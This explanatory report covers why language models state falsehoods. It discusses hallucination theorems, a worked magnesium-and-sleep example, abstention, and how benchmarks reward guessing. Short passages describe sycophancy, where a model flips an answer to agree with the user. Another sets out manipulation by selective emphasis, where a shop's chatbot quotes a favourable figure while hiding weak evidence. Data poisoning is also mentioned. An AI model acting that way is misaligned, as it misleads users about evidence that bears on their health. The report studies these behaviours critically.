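# Keeping AI systems in line with scientific evidence, and how they come to misinform and manipulate

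## What it means for a model's answer to match the evidence

A language model is a computer program, trained to predict text, that produces answers one word or word-piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people now ask them questions they would once have asked a search engine or a doctor, such as whether a vaccine is safe, how fast the seas are rising, or whether a supplement is worth the money. The answers are often right. When they are wrong, it can be hard to notice, because a false sentence is as fluent as a true one. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood from a model a hallucination, and they have spent several years studying how often hallucinations occur, what causes them and how they affect readers. The results depend on what counts as a wrong answer, which is not obvious, because an answer can contain no false sentences and still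 leave its reader much too sure of something.

### How a model produces an answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given the fragment "magnesium may help you", for example, the model assigns a probability to every word-piece in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model reproduces grammar, spelling and many facts, since most of what people write about topics like the boiling point of water is correct. But *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model is given only examples of fluent language. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but pretraining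 is mathematically bound to leave some errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, through further training on example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. Often a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters can easily prefer a wrong answer if it is clear and agreeable and they do not look it up. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a legal analysis of hallucination, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that this kind of feedback cannot guarantee truth and may teach models to please. Automatic rewards do better where an answer key exists, as in arithmetic, but they reward agreement with the key, and most questions about supplements do not have one.

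The rest depends on the model's input, which includes the question, the conversation so far, instructions from the company that runs the service and, often, pages from a search. In retrieval, the system searches a document collection or the web and adds the results to the input before the model answers. The model continues from all of that text, so a page from a health agency and a page from a shop selling capsules can influence the answer in different directions. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, counts incomplete and outdated sources among the weaknesses that remain after developers add retrieval. Developers can also add a checking step, such as a second search on each sentence of a draft. Without such a step, no part of the process checks whether a sentence is true, and the step itself compares the sentence only with other text, not directly with the world.

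### Three standards

Factuality is whether a statement is true. Faithfulness is whether the source in the model's input, or the one it cites, supports the statement. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful but still false. Grounding, the practice of tying each statement in an answer to a source that supports it, therefore leads to true answers only when the sources are accurate.

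An answer should also fairly represent how strong the evidence is. This standard has no settled name, and tests that mark answers right or wrong tend to miss it. Li and colleagues argue from this gap that the more a system sounds like a factual authority, the more it risks giving users a false sense of certainty. Their argument is conceptual, but the distinction between being correct and representing the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on an experiment. A related idea is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration concerns the model's confidence in its own claims, whereas strength of evidence concerns the studies that exist, so a well-calibrated model can be 95% sure that the evidence on some question is poor.

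Published definitions do not follow these distinctions. OpenAI uses "hallucination" for plausible but false statements. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, calls a statement a factual hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even if it happens to be true. A lucky guess at someone's birthday is therefore a hallucination under the survey's definition but not under OpenAI's. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, uses "faithfulness" for whether the model interpreted the question correctly, and its graders mark cautious answers as free of hallucination. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore measure different things, depending on the definitions used.

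### Magnesium and sleep, claim by claim

Magnesium is a useful case because its reputation runs well ahead of the trials. NCCIH's *In the News*, a bulletin from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, describes its popularity on social media as an ingredient of a "sleepy girl mocktail". Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps sleep and receives this reply, which is an invented illustration:

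> Yes. A 2021 review found that older adults with insomnia fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner on magnesium than on placebo. They also slept longer. The glycinate form works best. High doses can cause diarrhoea, but magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia.

The review cited in the reply is real. *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults* (Mah and Pitre, 2021) covers three randomised trials with 151 participants in total. Only two of the trials, with 55 people in the analysis, had data on how long people took to fall asleep. In the pooled results, people on magnesium fell asleep 17.36 minutes sooner, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from about 7 to 27 minutes. They also slept 16 minutes longer on average, but the interval ran from 6 minutes less sleep to 38 minutes more, so that result is also consistent with no effect.

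An atomic claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. The reply contains about five atomic claims, depending on how finely one divides it.

| Claim | Is it true? | Does the cited review support it? | Is it fair about the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review found that older adults fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner | Yes | Yes | No: it leaves out the 55 people and the reviewers' low confidence |
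| They also slept longer | Unsettled | No: the difference was not statistically significant | No |
| Glycinate works best | Unknown | No: the trials used oxide and citrate | No |
| High doses can cause diarrhoea | Yes | No: the reviewers had no data on side effects | Yes |
| Magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia | No | No: the reviewers called the literature "substandard" | No |

No claim passes on every count. The diarrhoea warning is true, and NCCIH gives it, but a reader who followed the citation would not find it there. Slumber Studios' *Magnesium for sleep*, a blog post from a company that makes bedtime audio, reports finding no trial that compares glycinate with citrate or oxide. A company blog is weak evidence that no such trial exists, but anyone who claims glycinate "works best" is responsible for producing one.

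The 17-minute sentence matches the review's abstract, but it would mislead a reader. Even NCCIH's short summary attributes the finding about falling asleep to three studies and 151 participants, when the figure comes from two studies and 55 participants. A reply that met all three standards would be less striking. It would say that a few small trials suggest magnesium may help some older adults fall asleep a little sooner, that the reviewers had limited confidence in the figure, and (with a second citation) that high doses can upset the stomach.

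### What "verified" can mean

People may call a scientific claim verified after very different amounts of checking, sometimes after a single study. Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, randomly assigned 155 adults in Germany to take magnesium or placebo capsules for four weeks. Scores on a 28-point insomnia questionnaire fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and 2.3 with placebo. The effect was small, and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the secondary measures, which included fatigue, daytime sleepiness and stress, differed significantly between the groups. An observational study from 2026, *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, found no association between taking magnesium and sleeping better. But its participants chose whether to take the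 supplement, and people who choose to take it probably differ from those who don't in diet and general care for their health. A model could accurately cite either study and give opposite answers about whether magnesium improves sleep.

A systematic review guards against that kind of picking by collecting every study that meets criteria set in advance. Its result is still only as reliable as those studies, so reviewers grade how certain it is. Mah and Pitre used GRADE, a common scheme with four levels. At "high", reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and at "moderate" they are moderately confident. At "low", the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and at "very low" it probably is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses a level for each serious weakness. The 17-minute figure lost one level because the trial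 reports gave so little detail about how people were randomised and how their group assignments were concealed. It lost another because 55 participants are too few for a precise estimate, which left it at low. The result for deep sleep lost a further level because deep sleep is only a stand-in for the insomnia symptoms that patients care about.

More trials have not obviously raised the certainty rating. According to Slumber Studios, a 2026 review by Lopresti and colleagues found 12 trials, too varied to pool, and again rated the certainty low to very low. The evidence for sleep supplements in general is rated slightly higher. *Dietary Supplement Interventions and Sleep Quality Improvement*, a 2025 meta-analysis, rated the certainty moderate for several outcomes and high for none, although all its studies were randomised trials.

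Evidence grades also come with specific wording, which a model can lose when it paraphrases. *Associations between supplement intake and sleep quality among general population* (Kaipainen, 2026), an evidence summary for a Finnish guideline, gives level C to the statement that melatonin, vitamin D and some other supplements "may" improve sleep quality. A model that omits the "may" and the grade is making a different claim, even if it cites the same source.

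Expert consensus is a judgement on the evidence as a whole, usually from a panel or an agency. NCCIH says there is too little rigorous evidence to tell whether magnesium works for sleep disorders. Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) also calls the research limited and suggests starting with proven sleep habits. Neither concludes that magnesium fails, so a model that reported these judgements as "magnesium does not work" would misrepresent them as badly as one that wrote "proven".

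When a journal retracts a paper because of error or misconduct, the paper no longer counts as evidence. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper that had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The retraction does not remove copies and discussions of the paper from the text that models train on.

### Who decides

All of this assumes that someone has settled which reviews and agencies to trust, which is a serious objection because consensus changes and authorities disagree. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, but a bacterium turned out to cause most of them. Slumber Studios points out that US guidance caps magnesium from supplements at 350 mg a day, while British guidance regards 400 mg or less as unlikely to do harm. Mah and Pitre's review, in a peer-reviewed journal, suggested under 1 gram up to three times a day, so a model that followed it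 faithfully could recommend a dose above the levels in both countries' guidance. Li and colleagues also worry that systems built around a narrow idea of accuracy will draw large numbers of users towards the same views.

The best reply is that a model can report what the evidence is, how strong it is, and who judged it so and when, without treating any authority as final. "Most doctors now attribute ulcers to acid and stress" was true in 1980 and is still true of that year. The model still has to choose which authorities to cite, but readers can see that choice and dispute it. The objection keeps much of its force on questions that no panel has graded, because there the model grades the evidence itself, in ways shaped by what its developer rewarded.

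OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) asks the company's models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, with emphasis on "positions with the strongest scientific support", and to give competing views attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported they are. Someone still has to decide what makes a source reliable. Companies building on OpenAI's models can also change this default within limits.

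The same document ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer (declining or admitting ignorance), a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is a stated aim, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the Spec as an outline of "intended model behavior". The notes also record an August 2026 revision that clarifies, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

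A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another, and that can determine which model is preferable. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the older model scores 24 − 75*c* per hundred questions and the newer one 22 − 26*c*. The newer model therefore scores higher when *c* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. It is preferable, despite getting fewer answers right, if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

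The ranking suits questions with one correct answer. For the question about magnesium, the confident, correct answer is to say firmly that the evidence is weak, but a careless grader could mistake this for hedging.

### Several routes to the same false sentence

A model can produce the false claim "Magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia" for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. The claim may be an honest error, in which the model fills a gap with likely words and nothing in its training or input pushes it towards that particular falsehood. "Honest" here refers only to the absence of such a push, not to a state of mind.

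A model may also repeat misinformation, which is false information that was already in its training text or in a page it retrieved. Nan notes that models often add causal explanations in scientific-sounding language, which make the false claims more plausible. It is disinformation when people spread the falsehood on purpose, and data poisoning when they place false or harmful text where a model will learn from it. Better recall would not help in these cases, because the model already recalls its material well.

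Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate. A model might answer a neutral question about magnesium correctly, then change its answer when the user writes that magnesium obviously works. OpenAI's Spec requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so one way to test a model is to ask a question twice, once with an opinion attached, and compare the answers.

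Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or choices by bypassing or misleading their judgement rather than giving honest reasons. It can be done using only true sentences. A supplement shop could instruct its chatbot to quote the 17 minutes and never mention the 55 people or the low grade. OpenAI's Spec lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways a model might steer a user. A checker who asked only whether each atomic claim in the chatbot's reply was true and had a source would find nothing to correct.

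## Mathematical explanations of why models state falsehoods

The mathematics is most developed for honest errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Their *Nature* article sets out the mathematics behind OpenAI's 2025 explanation, and three of its four authors work or have worked for the company. Their central idea is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, some of its output will be false.

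### From recognising statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible statements a model might produce on a subject into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The sets contain |V| and |E| statements, respectively. Kalai and colleagues assume the best possible training text, in which every statement comes from V.

They then imagine a test called "Is it valid?". Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all true. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely. The task is to label every statement as valid or an error.

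Any language model can serve as a classifier in this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. This is a sensible place for the threshold. If the model's probabilities matched the source of the training text exactly, a valid statement at the threshold would turn up in the test exactly as often as any single error. The share of the test that the rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, err_iiv. The share of the model's own output that falls in E is its error rate, err. Theorem 1 connects the two:

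err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap. It covers all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and it is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it requires agreement at only one threshold.

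For example, suppose the only subject is one person's birthday, the training source always gives the right date, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below 1/364, the rule labels every date an error. That is correct for the random errors and wrong for the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so both totals are zero, and so is δ. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

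The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold counts as a mistake in the test, where it makes up 1/(2|E|) of the items. The model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The model's rate of output errors above the threshold is therefore at least double its rate of test errors there.

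Below the threshold, the test mistakes are true statements to which the model assigns too little probability. Suppose these make up 30% of the training source, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem, in which |V|/|E| allows for the true statements' share and δ for imperfect calibration.

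The theorem implies errors only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold. Raising all of those probabilities by the same small percentage, and lowering the others to compensate, would improve its predictions of the training text. When training can no longer improve the predictions, δ should therefore be near zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI includes some evidence from GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

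### Facts that appear only once

Misclassification is rare for spelling and common for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect on such facts using the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two strangers' birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

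The idea goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something new. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. It equals the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Each of these observations would have been new if it had come last, and no other observation would have been, so their share estimates the chance that the next one will be new. In the birthday example, the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is roughly 20%.

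Theorem 3 applies this to what the authors call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which nature picks at random from a fixed set, so that no person's birthday is a clue to anyone else's. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

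The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training, since training cannot depend on them. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the threshold rule then mislabels, on average, half of the test items about these unseen answers. Doubling this misclassification rate gives a lower bound on the error rate of about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

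Suppose that 20% of training examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong birthdays, N is 100 million and the model is calibrated, so that δ is zero. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, so the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms in their main text and give the figure as "at least 20%". With only one million examples, the third term is larger and the bound falls to about 7.7%. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and does not rule out any error rate.

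The supplement also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate, with the same numbers, is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound could not be much higher. This learner memorises every answer in its data. It abstains on the other questions as often as the training source does, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. This example helps to explain why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack an answer, and a model that copies how often they do so has not learned which answers are missing from its own training data.

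*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, offers some experimental support. In its controlled simulations, hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. Both results fit the formula, in which a larger δ permits a lower error rate. The datasets were tiny, though, and facts seen only once are hard to count in the text used to train a commercial chatbot.

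### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe base models, the ones that pretraining produces. Post-training can make δ large, which allows a model to make fewer errors. Theorem 3 also assumes that each fact has one standard wording and that users ask questions like those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The bound is uninformative for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as capital cities, but models rarely get those wrong.

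Scientific claims can be of either kind. A model can't infer the number of participants in a little-known trial from a pattern, just as it can't infer a stranger's birthday. "Magnesium is a proven remedy for insomnia" is a different sort of error. It overstates evidence that many people have written about, so the singleton rate doesn't apply to it.

Theorem 1 is broader, because misclassification can have causes other than a lack of patterns, such as a model that represents its subject badly. The simple language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use a pronoun earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both endings are equally common, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. In a more recent example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten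 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. The preprint also attributes errors to problems that are too hard to compute, questions unlike those in training, and falsehoods in the training text.

The singleton rate does not yet explain why models invent references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Books and papers tend to be listed in many places, including authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references, as counts later in this report show. Kalai and colleagues raise the problem themselves and point out that it does not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate but no maximum. They suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That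 is plausible, but they do not test it, and they infer the low singleton rate from how publishing works without counting references in any training data.

### Wrong answers despite the right facts

Models also make errors on facts that they state correctly when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to learned associations that override the facts in a question. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. They presumably do so because walking and short distances often occur together in text.

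In Hu and colleagues' mathematical model, a question activates two paths to an answer, one that takes the decisive detail into account and one that is a shortcut. The odds in favour of the shortcut's answer are roughly how much more common the shortcut is in the training text, multiplied by how much more strongly it leads to its answer than the correct path leads to the right one. This follows almost immediately from assuming that the wording of the question does not shift the balance between the two paths, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues present this as a special case and also give a version in which the question has a limited influence. For example, if the shortcut is 50 times as common in training and the question favours the correct path by a factor of 10, the shortcut is still five times as likely.

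The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The researchers paired scientists with similar careers and had Google's Gemini write a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Eight model settings from four companies then had to choose between the two names in 2,925 questions, without searching the web. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini's low rate may be partly due to its role in writing the questions. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

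The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low-effort setting, answered both simpler questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Across all eight settings, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both simpler questions correctly. In the remaining errors, it had missed at least one of the two, so missing knowledge still matters but cannot explain all the errors.

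It is less certain whether frequency in the training text is the cause. If models chose names because they appeared more often in that text, they should have made more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They made fewer in all eight settings. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, for example, was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a narrower link, for instance between a person and a prize. They could be right, but they had no access to the training data and could not measure how common any such link was. The best-supported finding is that models can have the relevant facts and still fail to use them.

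### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Under Theorem 1, a badly calibrated model can avoid errors, but bad calibration alone does not ensure that it will. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which assumes that true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones and that the training data don't help identify which unseen statements are true. They prove that any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. The result depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements, which excludes the common case in which a model learns a rule, such as how to add, and uses it to produce a true sentence absent from its training data.

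Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that no model a computer can run will be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. They use Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every model, at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

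The proof is valid, but it defines its "correct answers" only to contradict the models. It shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, but not how often a model is wrong about birthdays or magnesium in the actual one. Xu and colleagues also give natural examples, such as listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. The list doubles in length with each added character, so it soon outgrows what any existing model can produce. They acknowledge that their theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power, and that it does not apply when a model receives outside knowledge, for example from a database. This exception is large, because many chatbots now search the web. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, nevertheless concludes from the same diagonal argument that models free of hallucination are "mathematically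 impossible", and extends this to every architecture and training method.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For example, a model could fail on all of the infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, and users would hardly ever notice. The paper proves that with enough good training data the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even though the diagonal argument still holds. This result is also idealised. It assumes nothing about the structure of language, so the amount of data needed may be enormous. If the training text mentions a fact once or never, the data for that fact is insufficient by definition. The reply therefore works against the diagonal argument but does little to weaken the one about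 singletons.

### Abstention and its cost

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Its preprint describes a system that could never hallucinate because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

This is consistent with Theorem 1. In the one-person birthday example, a model that always responded "I don't know" would make no errors. But the training source always gives a date, so δ would be 1 and the lower bound would fall below zero. Pretraining works against a gap that large, so models are left to learn abstention in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstention by giving no credit for "I don't know" (see the next section). Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that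 answers any unseen question will be wrong in some formal world. The two positions are compatible because the model in OpenAI's example only has to be right about the actual world.

A system that abstains answers fewer questions, and in some subjects no program can avoid this loss. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may respond yes, no or "abstain" and must never give a wrong yes or no. Suppose such a system should say yes to statements that a formal theory proves and no to those it refutes. If the theory is strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, a program that always responds must abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often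 real models should abstain.

When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When they told it to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining meant about 6 fewer correct answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, but it also left most questions unanswered.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, found a similar pattern. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and Llama on 30.0%, a difference almost entirely due to Llama declining more questions. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions or more.

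*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers a model's hallucination rate. A lower rate therefore does not prove that the model abstains on the right questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If it withheld half of its answers at random, it would give about 20 wrong answers, but about 40% of the answers it gave would still be wrong. The paper therefore measures coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, separately from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Abstention is useful to the extent that risk falls as coverage falls.

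## Tests of what models recall without sources

Testing whether a model abstains on the right questions requires questions with known answers and a score that treats an abstention differently from a mistake. Most of the popular tests have such questions but score an abstention the same as a mistake. They also run without web search, so that the result reflects what the model learned in training rather than what it can look up.

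### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, published by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024, has 4,326 questions, such as one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The question writers looked for facts with a single answer that should not change over time, and kept a question only if a second person independently reached the same answer. They also favoured questions that GPT-4 got wrong. This makes SimpleQA much harder than ordinary use, so an error rate of 50% on it does not mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

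Another language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and labelling it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Developers often report only the share of correct answers, although Kalai and colleagues note that SimpleQA was not meant to be reported this way. Automatic grading works well when the answer is a name or a date. It is less reliable for long responses, which model graders sometimes accept even when the answer is wrong.

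### Long answers, claim by claim

Most answers that people read contain several statements, some true and some false. Min and colleagues developed FActScore in 2023 to score such answers. They had models write short biographies and used a language model to split each one into claims that state a single fact. The score is the share of these claims that Wikipedia supports. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%.

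FActScore counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia omits it, and it gives a perfect score to a biography that consists of one true sentence. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind addressed both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Its grader searches Google for each claim, and its score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that the search results support) and recall (the number of supported claims as a share of a target number). With a target of 40 claims, an answer with 20 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.62. An answer with a single supported claim and no others scores 0.05. The grader agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the grader correct in 76.

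Developers now commonly grade long answers this way. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to list the claims in each answer and check them. It also built HealthBench, in which graders mark 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Such criteria can cover what an answer should mention, so they can catch omissions that a count of false claims would miss. Omission is a problem in current models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software and was more likely to leave out key facts.

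Another limit of counting claims is that every claim has equal weight, so a wrong maximum dose lowers the score as much as a wrong year of publication.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can never gain by abstaining on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Whatever information the model has, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

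OpenAI's o4-mini looked slightly more knowledgeable than the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA because it guessed more often. Under ordinary conditions, its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, o4-mini's accuracy barely changed, because it already answered almost every question, and GPT-5-mini came out 1.6 points ahead.

The same researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its graders mark responses to real user requests out of 10. An unhelpful response gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up.

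Kalai and colleagues conclude that these scores help hallucination persist, because developers choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark results. The incentive exists and the conclusion is plausible, but the researchers document no case of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because of its accuracy score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Putting a price on errors

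The standard remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that has a probability *p* of being right will score, on average, *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) by guessing. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. With a penalty of 1, the same model should guess.

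| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for guessing at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The calculation works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If it is right 40% of the time when it is "60% sure", its average score for guessing is −1.4 when the penalty is 3.

Tests have penalized errors for decades, but Kalai and colleagues also state the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious the tester wants it to be. With an open rubric, the tester can measure whether the model answers freely when errors carry no penalty and holds back when the penalty is high.

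They tried this in February 2026 on four then-recent models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also gave each model a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each question twice and compared its answers. If they were consistent, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The idea is that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one the second time.

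In each pair of results below, the first number is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
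| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score. Grok 4's fell the most, from 0.49 to 0.36, but its score with a hidden penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Together, these scores imply that without the check, Grok 4 got about 49 of every 100 questions right and 47 wrong. With it, the model got 36 right and 15 wrong and abstained on the rest. The check thus removed 32 wrong answers, a gain that accuracy scoring doesn't count, at the expense of 13 right ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

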